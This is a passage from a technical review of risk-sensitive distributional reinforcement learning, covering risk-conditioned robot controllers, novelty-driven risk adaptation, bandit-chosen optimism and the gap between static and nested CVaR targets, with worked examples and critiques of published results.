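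A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that trains a language model with a risk-seeking objective and then a risk-averse one. Walder and Karkhanis move from risk-seeking to neutral, and RA-RLHF moves from neutral to risk-averse. With rewards of 0 and 1, the order would matter a great deal, because a model's failures on a problem form a tail barrier. At α = 0.2, CVaR counts only the worst 20% of attempts, so its gradient for a single problem is zero until the model solves that problem more than 80% of the time. A risk-averse stage could make a nearly reliable solution more reliable, but an earlier stage would have to find that solution and make it common.

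## Changing the level after training by operator setting or novelty signal

An agent can be trained at many risk levels at once, with the level chosen at run time. A human operator can choose it, or the agent can compute it from a signal such as how unfamiliar its surroundings are. This helps when the designer doesn't know the right level in advance, or when the right level depends on the situation. A risk schedule is of little use in those cases because it moves the agent through a range of levels toward a single target.

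### The level as an input

Changing the level of a finished agent can go wrong, as in the earlier door example, because its return distributions still describe how it behaved in training. A risk-conditioned agent avoids this by taking the level as an input, so it can learn that the door leads to B at α = 1 and to A at α = 0.25, and open the door in both cases.

Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, built such an agent for a wheeled robot that has to pass a series of waypoints without hitting obstacles. IQN compares actions one by one, which is impossible when speed and turning rate can take any value. Their algorithm, RC-DSAC, therefore trains two networks, a critic that learns the quantiles of the return and an actor π that outputs the action. Both receive the risk level. Apart from a bonus for varied behaviour,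 the actor learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim U[0,1]}\left[Z_{\alpha\tau}(s,a;\alpha)\right],\qquad a=\pi(s;\alpha)$$

The risk level α appears twice in Z. The subscript ατ restricts the average to the worst fraction α of returns, as in IQN. The α after the semicolon is an input that lets the critic account for how cautiously the robot will act later.

At the start of each training episode, the robot draws a risk level uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps it for the whole episode. A second version uses the power distortion, with a parameter drawn between −2 and 0. When the robot replays a stored transition, it can use either the level at which it collected the data or a newly drawn one. Drawing a new level lets the robot learn cautious behavior from data collected at bolder levels. A schedule has to put the bold phase first to get the same benefit.

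Uniform sampling gives the most cautious settings little training. Only one episode in twenty has a level below 0.05, although caution changes fastest there.

### Collisions at each setting

Choi and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes in 500 randomly generated simulated environments, then tested each one for 10 episodes in each of 50 new environments. They limited the robot's sensors to an arc of about 86 degrees in front in the "narrow" condition and to one reading every 20 degrees in the "sparse" condition. The table gives collisions and reward per episode for the CVaR version with redrawn levels, for agents trained at a single level, and for soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm without return distributions.

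| Agent | Level | Collisions, narrow | Reward, narrow | Collisions, sparse | Reward, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-DSAC | 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| | 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| | 0.75 | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
| | 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| Single level | 0.25 | 1.05 | 432 | 0.76 | 417 |
| | 0.75 | 0.72 | 300 | 0.63 | 515 |
| SAC | none | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |

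The four RC-DSAC rows come from the same trained network, so random variation between training runs can't explain the differences between them. Lowering the level from 1 to 0.5 cut collisions by about half under both conditions, with almost no loss of reward. Lowering it further to 0.25 in the narrow condition reduced reward by another 47 points and didn't reduce collisions any further.

The comparison with single-level agents is less reliable, because each of those agents is a separate training run and the reward of 300 may reflect a bad run. Averaged over both distortions, RC-DSAC had 0.64 collisions in the narrow condition and 0.26 in the sparse one, compared with 0.91 and 0.68 for the single-level agents. When it reused the original levels instead of drawing new ones, it had 0.95 and 0.44. That fits the idea that cautious settings benefit from data collected at bolder ones.

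In this comparison, the agent that had to learn all the risk levels did at least as well overall as the others with the same number of updates, although Schubert and colleagues object that training across many levels takes far more data.

An operator could also control caution by changing the penalty for collisions. Choi and colleagues trained a risk-neutral agent that took the size of the penalty as an input. Doubling the penalty reduced collisions from 1.23 to 0.81 in the sparse condition but only from 1.60 to 1.58 in the narrow one.

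A real robot then drove a 53.7-metre office course, once in each direction per setting. RC-DSAC had no collisions at its most cautious setting for either distortion and one at each of the bolder settings, while SAC had five. The single-level agents had no collisions, but the one trained at 0.25 took 141 and 128 seconds, compared with 107 and 114 for RC-DSAC at the same level. Two runs per setting are enough to show that the policy works outside the simulator, but too few to rank the risk-sensitive agents by safety.

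### A quadruped in front of a step

In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) extended the operator's range to include risk-seeking settings. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal, receives a risk setting along with its speed command. During training in simulation, they drew a setting uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5 with each new command. The setting is the parameter of a Wang distortion, which turns the critic's quantiles into a single value. PPO then reinforces actions that do better than that value. At settings outside the trained range, the robot still walked stably and behaved even more cautiously or more daringly.

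A version with CVaR did worst of the variants they tried, possibly because CVaR ignores part of the distribution. They also tried scaling the reward for following the speed command. At the most cautious setting this reward was zero, and the robot learned to stand still.

In simulation, more cautious settings made the robot fall less, follow its speed command less closely and earn a higher average return. That matches the advantage of pessimistic training in Safety Gym, though here each variant was trained only once. On an obstacle course, the risk-averse robot walked slowly down steep stairs without falling and would not climb a 55 cm barrier. The risk-seeking robot got over the barrier in most attempts but usually fell on the stairs.

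The hardware test used steps of 27 and 41 cm and a commanded speed of 1.2 metres per second. Schneider and colleagues counted a refusal when the robot made no active attempt to climb. They report eight tries per setting on the high step and seven on the low one, but their percentages only make sense if those numbers are swapped, so the counts below swap them.

| Setting | 27 cm: refused | 27 cm: failed | 27 cm: climbed | 41 cm: refused | 41 cm: failed | 41 cm: climbed |
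|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

(Anyone reusing the method should check the sign of the parameter, because positive values mean risk aversion in the paper's formulas and risk-seeking in its hardware results.)

The setting changed whether the robot tried the high step. The robot refused in six of seven trials under one setting and in none of seven under another, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But it did not get up that step under any setting. On the low step, it succeeded five times with the risk-seeking setting and once with the neutral one, a gap that would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the two were equally good.

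The seven failures on the high step under the risk-neutral setting also suggest a problem that no risk setting can fix. A robot that accurately estimated its chances on that step would have had little reason to try, unless failed attempts carried almost no penalty. Training in simulation may have led the robot to overestimate its chances, and a risk level only reweights the outcomes that the robot met in training. The risk-averse setting did prevent most of the failures, but a person had to know to use it for this step.

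### A level set by unfamiliarity

Automatic Risk Adaptation (ARA), by Schubert and colleagues, sets the risk level according to how unfamiliar the current state is, instead of having an operator choose it. It measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation, in which one neural network, f, has fixed random weights and a second, g, learns to reproduce f's output in the states the agent visits. The error of g is small in states like those it has trained on and larger elsewhere. Because f always gives the same output for the same state, randomness in the environment doesn't keep the error high, so the error measures epistemic uncertainty.

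ARA converts the error into a CVaR level at each step:

$$u(s)=\|f(s)-g(s)\|^2,\qquad \alpha(s)=e^{-u(s)/\bar u}$$

where ū is the running average of the error. A state with a tenth of the average error gets a level of 0.90, one with the average error gets 0.37, and one with three times the average gets 0.05. In the choice between A and B, the agent would switch to the safe action A once the error exceeded 69% of its average.

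Schubert and colleagues expect unfamiliar states to be dangerous because an agent penalized for falling learns to avoid situations that lead to falls, which keeps those situations rare in its data. A high error is therefore a sign that a failure may be close.

ARA's signal is epistemic, but the level it sets acts on the learned return distribution, which in principle describes only the randomness of the environment. If the network predicts that A always returns 6, A scores 6 at every level, however unfamiliar the state is. In practice, the estimates in unfamiliar states will often be spread out anyway, which would reduce this mismatch.

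### What the factor of seven and the 14% measure

Schubert and colleagues begin their case for a changing level with a small gridworld in which wind can turn the agent towards lava. They computed the best values for a light south wind, then applied levels in steps of 0.1 under other winds, with 100 episodes per level. Under an east wind, the best level was 0.9, and the failure rate ranged from 34% at that level to 49% at the worst. Under a north wind, the best level was 0.1, and the failure rate ranged from 22% to 33%. They conclude that no fixed level suits every wind. But with about ten levels and 100 episodes each, chance alone would produce gaps this large, so the experiment doesn't establish that the best level changed.

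The locomotion tests are more informative. They add ARA to DSAC, the single-level algorithm that RC-DSAC extends, and compare the resulting agent with a neutral agent and with agents whose risk level is fixed at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Each agent was trained five times. In two of the tasks, a simulated four-legged "ant" and a one-legged hopper, torso mass and foot friction changed by up to 20% between episodes.

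On the ant task, ARA's final return was at least 14% above every baseline's. The claim about generalisation is based on this result, but the paper describes no separate set of masses and frictions for testing. The result therefore shows that ARA learned better under varied conditions, without showing whether it coped better with conditions it had never met. On the hopper task, ARA did about as well as the agent fixed at 0.75 and slightly better than the neutral one, though it reached that performance three times as fast as the neutral agent. On the ant task, 0.75 was the worst level, and its return was about 60% of ARA's. A designer who doesn't know which fixed level suits a task could therefore gain a lot from ARA, even on tasks where ARA only matches the best fixed level.

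The factor of seven comes from a different task, in which a two-legged walker crosses terrain with obstacles. The walker earns up to 300 points for distance and loses 100 if it falls. ARA fell least often throughout training, and by the end it fell a quarter as often as the neutral agent and a seventh as often as the fixed-level agents.

However, the agents fixed at 0.5 and 0.75 earned higher average returns than ARA. Since ARA fell less often and so incurred fewer penalties, it must have earned less for distance. A walker that stops in front of an obstacle never falls, so some of the reduction in falls may come from caution like the quadruped's refusals. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between performance and safety, but they don't separate episodes in which the walker finished the course from those in which it only stayed upright.

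These experiments also provide little evidence about deployment. The agents were still learning when Schubert's group evaluated them, and the risk level affected only the updates to the policy network. If that network doesn't receive the risk level as an input, a trained policy would not become more cautious when it enters an unfamiliar state. A risk-conditioned policy like RC-DSAC's would become more cautious if the novelty signal set its risk-level input.

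### Two other ways to set the level

Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, built a controller called ART-IQN for a 27.5-gram drone that detects obstacles with four lasers. Training uses a random risk level α in each episode, and the controller adapts the level only afterwards. In flight it starts at the neutral level, α = 1, lowers α when the lower half of the predicted return distribution spreads out, and raises α when the spread narrows. Because these changes add up, the level depends only on how the current spread compares with the spread at take-off. The spread reflects chance or limited sensing, not unfamiliarity. In simulated environments with twelve obstacles, the drone succeeded in 70% of flights and collided in 15%, while the best fixed level, 0.25, gave 67% and 25%. With only 100 flights per setting, the difference in success could be noise. ART-IQN's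 speed advantage over a drone fixed at 0.1 is clearer, since that drone collided about as often (17%) but took 18.5 seconds instead of 11.8. In 15 real flights each, neither ART-IQN nor the drone fixed at 0.1 crashed, while the neutral drone crashed five times.

*DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures unfamiliarity by the disagreement among several networks, as ORAC does. It applies CVaR to the spread of the networks' estimates of an action's average return and stays neutral about chance. This avoids ARA's mismatch, because the level acts on the epistemic uncertainty itself. For each state and action, a Follow-the-Leader rule picks the level between 0.1 and 1 at which the action's score would have changed least over training so far, with a random push towards higher levels. After T steps, the total change exceeds that of the best fixed level by an amount that grows only with √T.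 Keeping the score stable does not necessarily make the policy safe, however. In Liu's drone task, DRL-ORA succeeded more often than TOP, which selects levels by the return they earn, but also collided more often. With twelve obstacles, DRL-ORA succeeded in 64% of flights and collided in 28%, compared with 60% and 26% for TOP. With two obstacles, the figures were 92% and 6% for DRL-ORA and 90% and 1% for TOP.

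### Whether unfamiliarity should mean caution

ARA makes the agent more cautious where it has little experience, while Keramati's agent is more optimistic there and becomes less so with more visits. Like Keramati's optimism, random network distillation was originally meant to encourage exploration, specifically when rewards are rare.

Optimism and caution about unfamiliar actions can both be right, because they suit different stages. During training, an agent that tries an unfamiliar action may lose reward now, but it learns something that improves its later choices. Once training has stopped and the network is fixed, the agent learns nothing from trying the action, and only the risk remains. In a simulator, a fall wastes only a little computing time, while leaving a strategy untried may mean missing the best policy. This suggests a rule that favours unfamiliar states during simulated training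 and avoids them in deployment. A robot that learns in the real world risks harm if it tries unfamiliar actions and may miss a better policy if it avoids them, so neither optimism nor caution is obviously right for it.

The reason to expect danger in unfamiliar states is also weakest early in training, because it depends on the agent having already explored the safe states and learned to avoid the dangerous ones. At the beginning the agent has done neither, so a high error is weak evidence of whether a state is safe.

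ARA's results show signs of this problem. On the ant task with constant mass and friction, the runs that performed worse had lower risk levels, and Schubert and colleagues say the caution hindered exploration. On another walking task, ARA earned about 23% more reward than the agent with its risk level fixed at 0.25, but less than the neutral agent.

They also tested two other formulas for the level, 1 − u and 1 − u², with u measured relative to its average. The exponential formula did much better on the ant task, which they attribute to its greater sensitivity to small errors. But e⁻ᵘ is never smaller than 1 − u, so the exponential formula is never more cautious than the linear one. At the average error it gives a level of 0.37, while both alternatives give zero. The result could therefore equally mean that less caution about unfamiliar states helps learning. All three formulas lower the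 level as the error rises, so the test doesn't show whether lowering it works better than raising it.

Wu and colleagues found evidence for both cautious and bold starts. In CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, they changed an IQN agent's level at preset times. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 and then returning it to 0.1 beat every fixed level they tried, which favours caution at the start. But when DRL-ORA chose its own levels in the drone task and in a packing problem, it began with high levels and lowered them after the networks' disagreement grew. This is partly because DRL-ORA starts at the maximum level by design. In the packing problem, which involves no chance, a fixed level of 1 also clearly beat 0.1. The difference may come from the tasks. In CartPole the agent earns reward by keeping the pole up, so caution also helps it earn reward, while a packing agent risks nothing by trying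 a new combination.

None of the five papers compares a novelty rule with its reverse, or trains an agent with one and deploys it with the other. ART-IQN comes closest to separating the two stages, since it draws risk levels at random in training and adapts them only in flight. But its signal isn't novelty, and Liu's group didn't test adaptation during training. A direct test would train one group of agents to favour unfamiliar states and another to avoid them, then deploy each group both with and without a cautious response to novelty. It would need to count failures in both training and deployment.

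How an agent explores during training would also affect how often a cautious rule takes effect after deployment. An agent that explored boldly has seen more states, so the predictor's error will be low in more places and the rule will rarely take effect. An agent that avoided unfamiliar states throughout training will encounter more of them once deployed, and the same rule will make it cautious in places that are safe.

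## How the level an agent acts on departs from the level its designer set

The effective level is the risk level that an agent's choices correspond to, and in several earlier cases it differed from the target. The maze agent trained with a schedule alone kept a risk-neutral policy at a nominal level of 0.05, and a rounding error left the option-exercise agents at 0.15 instead of 0.2. Such gaps can also arise without any fault in the training. A controller that sets the level during training may do so for a purpose other than the designer's. Even if the designer fixes the level, the agent may apply it in a way that doesn't optimise the worst fraction of whole episodes.

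### Levels chosen by the return they earn

Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let a controller choose how optimistic an agent should be. Their method is TOP, the rival to DRL-ORA in the drone tests described earlier. It trains two critics, each of which learns the quantiles of the return. For each quantile level k it combines the two estimates into

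$$\tilde q_k = \bar q_k + \beta\sigma_k,\qquad \sigma_k=\frac{|q_{1,k}-q_{2,k}|}{\sqrt 2}$$

where q̄ is their average. The critics' disagreement σ measures epistemic uncertainty, so β is not a CVaR level. The agent uses these adjusted quantiles both in its learning targets and to improve its policy.

There are two settings. At β = 0 the agent uses the plain average of the critics, which Moskovitz and colleagues call optimistic because learned values tend to be too high. At β = −1 it uses a value below both critics. A multi-armed bandit, a rule that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the results, chooses the setting at the start of each episode. It picks option d with a probability p(d) proportional to e^{w(d)}, then updates the weight of the option it used:

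$$w(d)\leftarrow w(d)+0.1\,\frac{R_m-R_{m-1}}{p(d)}$$

R_m is the total reward of the current episode and R_{m−1} that of the one before.

Suppose a bandit of this kind chooses between CVaR levels for the A/B example, where A always returns 6 and B returns 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. Levels above 0.5 lead to B, which returns 8 on average, and levels below 0.5 lead to A, which returns 6. A bandit that selects by average return will therefore favour levels above 0.5. If the designer wanted 0.25, this is the wrong choice, because at that level B's CVaR is only 2, while A's is 6. More data wouldn't correct this, because the signal doesn't include the designer's target. Average return also doesn't distinguish a level of 1 from 0.6, since both lead to B.

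With TOP's update, the level the bandit settles on can depend as much on luck as on average rewards. Suppose the bandit has two options, levels 0.25 and 1, and already picks 1 in 99% of episodes. When it next tries 0.25, the reward is 6. If the previous episode's reward was 10, the weight for 0.25 falls by 0.1 × 4/0.01 = 40, and the bandit will practically never try that level again. If the previous reward was 0, the weight rises by 60 and the bandit switches to 0.25 permanently, because the reward is then 6 every time and the weights stop changing. This follows from the formula as printed, and a cap on the weights or a minimum probability for each option would prevent it.

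Moskovitz and colleagues plotted how often the bandit chose optimism over the course of training, averaged over ten runs. It chose optimism more often over time on the Humanoid task and less often on Hopper. On Ant, it chose optimism steadily less often until about halfway through training, then more often again. An average over ten runs can't show whether each run mixed the two settings or different runs settled on different ones.

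TOP's only goal is a high average return, so its movement between optimism and pessimism is not a departure from a target. After a million steps, it averaged 6,336 on Ant and 13,144 on HalfCheetah, while an agent with the same kind of critics but fixed pessimism averaged 5,642 and 11,170. Moskovitz and colleagues also trained agents fixed at each of the two settings. Optimism did better on HalfCheetah and pessimism did better on Hopper, and TOP matched the better setting on both tasks. The designer therefore didn't need to know which setting suits the task, but switching didn't beat the right fixed setting. Moskovitz and colleagues claim in an appendix that TOP did beat every fixed choice on Ant, but the figure they cite covers only HalfCheetah and Hopper.

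The bandit may not reliably find the best level even for average return. A later paper, *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021), found that moderate pessimism helped on the Walker and Ant tasks but that the bandit failed to discover it. The paper suggests that improvement from one episode to the next is a poor measure of how efficiently the agent is learning on these tasks. The bandit also gets only one signal per episode. The paper's alternative method estimates the critics' current bias and adjusts the pessimism after every optimisation step. It did visibly better than the bandit in three other control tasks.

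### A level predicted at every step

*RMIX* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lets each agent in a StarCraft team choose a new CVaR level at every step. A small network compares the agent's current return distribution with a summary of what the agent has seen and done, and outputs one of ten levels from 0.1 to 1. The agent picks the action with the highest CVaR at that level, and a mixing network combines the agents' CVaR values into a team value.

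The level predictor learns from the same loss as the rest of the network. This loss is the squared gap between C and a target made up of the observed reward and the discounted value of the next state. RMIX's selector is thus not paid in return, as TOP's is, but the target level is missing from its signal too. The convergence proof uses the update

$$C(s,u)\leftarrow \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,u)+\gamma\max_{u'}C(s',u')\right]$$

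which has the same form as the ordinary risk-neutral update. Repeating it leads to the highest attainable average return, whatever name C has. For a single agent with the A/B choice, the reward after B is 10 or 0, and the value with the smallest squared error is 8, B's average. If the agent's return distribution is accurate, only α = 1 gives that value. If the distribution is free to shift, any α can give it, and the number no longer describes the agent's attitude to risk.

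Two details of the method further weaken the link between the level the designer set and the level an agent acts on. Individual rewards are unknown in a team game, so each agent's distribution is trained with its own CVaR value in place of the reward, and a level of 0.3 doesn't refer to the worst 30% of the team's returns. The printed formula for CVaR also adds up the low outcomes without dividing by α, so at α = 0.5 it would score B at 3 instead of 6. This shrinks every action's value by the same factor, so the order of actions at a given level doesn't change, but the predictor could reduce its loss by using α simply to rescale values.

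Qiu and colleagues plotted the learned risk levels for one episode on the corridor map, where six Zealots face 24 Zerglings. One agent draws many of the enemies away, and its level is 0.3 at the second step. The level falls further once the agent is cornered and is plotted as zero when it dies. Another agent has low levels while it walks alone through the corridor with little health left, and higher ones when teammates arrive. Near the end, with few enemies left, two agents have a level of 1. This looks like sensible caution, but the plot covers a single episode with a finished model, so it shows how the level varies with the situation, not how it changed during training.

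RMIX won more battles than existing methods on six maps, with five runs each. On two of the maps, Qiu and colleagues also tested agents with α, the risk level, fixed at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 1. These agents also learned well, but more slowly than those with the predictor. Qiu and colleagues describe the predictor partly as a way of tuning α automatically, and they prove that a lower α reduces the tendency of learned values to be too high. As in TOP, the level corrects errors in the learned values to help the team win more often, so a designer who wants a particular degree of caution needs a different method.

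### Static and nested measures

A fixed level can also miss its target, because "the worst 10%" has more than one meaning in a task with several steps. A static risk measure ρ applies once, to the return of the whole episode. A nested risk measure (often called dynamic) applies at every step to the reward plus the value of what follows:

$$\text{static: }\ \rho(R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2R_2+\dots)\qquad \text{nested: }\ \rho\bigl(R_0+\gamma\rho(R_1+\gamma\rho(R_2+\dots))\bigr)$$

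Suppose that each of two independent steps loses 10 with probability 0.1, without discounting. At α = 0.1, the nested measure averages the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, which gives −10 for the second step and −20 for both steps together. Over the whole episode, both steps lose 1% of the time and exactly one loses 18% of the time. The worst tenth of episodes therefore contains one part double losses and nine parts single losses, and the static CVaR is −11.

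A static measure would give −20 only at a level of 0.01 or below, so the nested level of 0.1 has an effective level of at most 0.01 here. The gap grows with task length: with ten such steps, the nested value is −100 and the static value is about −28. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes this as compounding the risk of poor outcomes at every step.

A nested measure can be less cautious than a static one at the same level. Suppose an agent wins 10 only if two steps both succeed, each with probability 0.7. It fails 51% of the time, so the static CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0. The nested measure values the second step at 4, because failures make up three fifths of the worst half of that step's outcomes. Applying the same calculation to the first step values the whole gamble at 1.6. Offered a certain payoff of 1 instead, an agent using the nested measure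 would still choose the gamble, while one using the static measure would take the certain payoff. The static measure reaches 1.6 at a level of about 0.61, so the nested agent takes more risk here than its nominal level suggests. No single conversion between the two kinds of level works for every task.

*On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes that nested measures fit the step-by-step equations of reinforcement learning, while static ones are often easier to interpret. Nested measures are time-consistent, so a plan that is best at the start stays best when the agent reconsiders it later. With a static measure, which is time-inconsistent, an agent that reapplies the measure partway through an episode may want to abandon the plan that was best at the start.

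### Reapplying the level in each state

Implicit quantile networks rank actions by the CVaR of the return from the current state onward, which is neither the nested nor the static measure. It differs from the nested measure because the learned distributions keep all the later randomness instead of replacing it with a CVaR value. It differs from the static measure because it does not account for what the agent has already earned or which outcomes it has already avoided.

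Suppose an episode begins with a reward of 0 or 20, at equal odds, and then offers a choice between A and B. The designer wants the best average over the worst 30% of episodes. Every episode that starts with 20 ends with at least 20, and every episode that starts with 0 ends with at most 10, so the worst 30% all start with 0. Since half of all episodes start with 0, the worst 30% make up 60% of that half. After a 0, the agent should therefore compare A and B at a level of 0.6, where B scores 6.67 and A scores 6. An agent following the per-state rule uses 0.3 again, so it scores B at 3.33 and picks A, which lowers the CVaR of the whole episode from 6.67 to 6. Over whole episodes, A is the right choice after a 0 only if the target is below 0.25, so the agent acts more cautiously than its setting of 0.3 calls for.

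*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) proves by small counterexamples that this rule can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither the static nor the nested measure. The table gives numbers for these counterexamples and for the example above.

| Task | Level | Best for the static measure | Best for the nested measure | Choice of the per-state rule |
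|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 10 unless two events, each with probability 0.3, both occur; or take a certain 1 | 0.2 | gamble (5.5) | certain 1 | gamble |
| Win 10 only if two events, each with probability 0.7, both occur; or take a certain 1 | 0.5 | certain 1 | gamble (1.6) | certain 1 |
| First reward 0 or 20, then A or B | 0.3 | B after a 0 | A | A |

The per-state rule agrees with the static measure in the first two tasks and with the nested one in the third. It goes wrong in the third task because a chance event comes before the decision. In the first two, the agent decides at the start, so the whole episode is still ahead of it.

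*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) applies the finding to several earlier methods, including those of Dabney et al., Keramati et al. and Schneider et al. For example, the agent of Keramati et al. still reapplies its risk level in each state after its optimism has faded.

Lim and Malik also tested the rule on a task with three decisions in a row. One action has an average reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other an average of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Over the whole episode, it is best to take the riskier action every time if the level is above about 0.625, and the safer one every time if it is below. For the last decision alone, the switch comes at about 0.83. (Calculating from the normal distribution gives 0.65 and 0.81, so their figures slightly overstate the gap.) At a target of 0.75, the per-state rule therefore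 picks the safer action in the last state, as if the target were below 0.65. This happens because the randomness in three independent rewards partly averages out, and an agent that looks only at the last reward doesn't take this into account.

Of the results from these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring an effective level, though it describes what the rule would choose with perfect information. In training, the per-state agent also had a lower CVaR than Lim and Malik's alternative at every level they tested.

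### Carrying the level through the episode

The example with 0 or 20 shows that an agent has to change its level within the episode to meet a fixed target. After a 0, the right level is 0.6. After a 20, it is 0, because nothing the agent does there can affect the worst 30%. Weighted by the probability of each start, these levels average 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, which is the target. *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2026) makes the same point more generally, that with a static measure the agent's level shifts according to what has happened so far.

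A level that varies from step to step, like RMIX's, is therefore not a fault in itself. But RMIX's levels fell when an agent was in trouble, and a static target would often require them to rise. If every outcome from some position is among the worst 30% of episodes, all of them count equally, so the right level there is 1 and the agent should maximise its average outcome.

Lim and Malik's agent tracks a threshold s instead of a level. It works as follows:

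1. At the start, the agent picks the action with the highest CVaR and sets s to the α-quantile of that action's return.
2. After each reward r, it replaces s with (s − r)/γ, which is what the rest of the episode must still earn to reach the original threshold.
3. It picks the next action with the smallest expected shortfall below s.

In the example, an agent that plans to choose B after a first reward of 0 has a 0.3-quantile of 10. If the first reward is 0, the threshold stays at 10. A falls short of it by 4. B falls short by 10 with probability 0.2, which averages to 2, so the agent picks B. If the first reward is 20, the threshold drops to −10 and neither action falls short.

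However, the answer depends on where the threshold starts. An agent that has learned to choose A after a 0 has a 0.3-quantile of 6. With 6 as the threshold, A never falls short, while B falls short by 1.2 on average, so the agent keeps choosing A and its quantile stays at 6. It would switch to B only if the threshold exceeded 7.5. A policy gradient can also keep an agent on A. If the agent picks B after a 0 with probability p, its CVaR falls from 6 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5, then rises to 6.67 at p = 1. The gradient therefore pushes an agent that starts with p below 0.5 towards A.

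A risk-neutral start would help here, because maximising the average leads the agent to B, and it then stays with B when the level drops to 0.3. In the maze, however, a neutral start led to the wrong path. A neutral start helps when the neutral policy lies on the same side of such a dip as the best cautious policy.

*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* objects that Lim and Malik estimate the threshold from the distribution the agent has learned, which can keep the agent from the best policy, as in the calculation above. It also points out that they don't prove convergence, which Lim and Malik acknowledge is an open question. The paper's own method has a convergence proof, works for other risk measures too, and did better in the paper's tests. Lim and Malik's results about the correct policy also assume that a single best policy exists and that it doesn't depend on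 past rewards.

Agents that replay old experience can also end up using outdated thresholds. Lim and Malik store the threshold with each transition, and they note that reusing a stored threshold is a problem once the return distribution has changed a lot. A risk schedule would make this worse, because every change in α also moves the quantile that sets the threshold.

### Results with whole-episode targets

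Lim and Malik tested their agent on exercising a put option (the right to sell a stock at a fixed price) within 100 days. They trained it on simulated prices fitted to ten large American stocks from 2005 to 2015. The agent had a higher CVaR than the per-state rule across risk levels, both on simulated prices and on real ones from 2016 to 2019, and its advantage was largest at low levels. Each trained policy was tested on only ten episodes of real prices, so its worst tenth is a single episode, although the results average over three policies for each of the ten stocks.

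The advantage comes from judging each situation against all the episodes that could have happened. It can't come from remembering earlier rewards, because the option pays only once, at the end. When the price has moved badly, almost every remaining outcome is in the bad tail, so the agent should be close to risk-neutral, but the per-state rule is equally cautious at every price.

Lim and Malik also trained agents at α = 0.25 on the Atari game Asterix, with three runs of 30 million steps and 100 test episodes each. The agent that tracked a threshold had the best average over its worst quarter of episodes. The per-state agent did worse than a risk-neutral one, both on average and on the worst quarter, which it was meant to improve. Asterix was one of the two games where Dabney and colleagues found that caution clearly helped. The results don't strictly conflict, because Dabney's group reported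 the game score, while Lim and Malik discounted rewards so the early part of the game counts most. Lim and Malik say that longer training might change the outcome.

Moghimi and Ku extend the approach to spectral risk measures, which average the quantiles with a weight φ that never increases from bad outcomes to good ones:

$$\mathrm{SRM}_\phi(Z)=\int_0^1F^{-1}(u)\,\phi(u)\,du$$

CVaR is the case in which φ equals 1/α up to level α and zero above it. Another case mixes CVaR with the plain average, so that good outcomes keep some weight. This makes blindness to success less likely, and a designer could specify the mixture as the target from the start.

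The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds fixed a function h that scores total returns, and improves the policy so that the average of h rises. It then recomputes h from the new policy's return distribution. For CVaR the function is

$$h(z)=q-\frac{1}{\alpha}\max(0,\,q-z)$$

where q is the current α-quantile, so this is again a moving threshold. The agent's state includes the discounted reward so far and the current discount factor, which together let it work out how any future reward will affect the total.

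Moghimi and Ku prove that, in a finite environment, the objective never falls from one round to the next and the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can still get stuck under this guarantee, as it does when it settles on A in the 0-or-20 example. They report that their algorithms consistently beat existing risk-sensitive methods in trading tasks and in simulated robot control, where the robot sometimes loses points for exceeding a limit on its speed or tilt. They also cover offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't explore to correct a mistaken choice.

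*Beyond CVaR* (2025) likewise optimises static spectral measures, and relates them to the intermediate measures that a whole-episode target implies later in the episode. Luo and Delage use a compromise that takes less computation. They track past rewards to set the quantile level in training but learn a policy that depends only on the current state. Such a policy is enough in the 0-or-20 example, where always choosing B is optimal, but not in tasks where the best action depends on earlier luck.

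### How to measure an effective level

Choices between gambles with known odds give the most direct reading. Suppose that B stays as it is and the certain payment from A is c instead of 6. An agent that acts on CVaR switches to A when c exceeds 10 − 2/α. If the switch happens at c, its effective level is

$$\alpha=\frac{2}{10-c}$$

An agent that switches at 2 has an effective risk level of 0.25, one that switches at 5 has 0.4, and one that switches at 8 is risk-neutral. Levels below 0.2 need a gamble that fails less often.

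The test should also offer the choice partway through an episode. In the 0-or-20 game with a target of 0.3, after a first reward of 0, an agent that keeps to the whole-episode target switches at a payment of 6.67, while one that reapplies 0.3 switches at 3.33. The designer can't tell the two agents apart if the test offers the choice only at the start of an episode.

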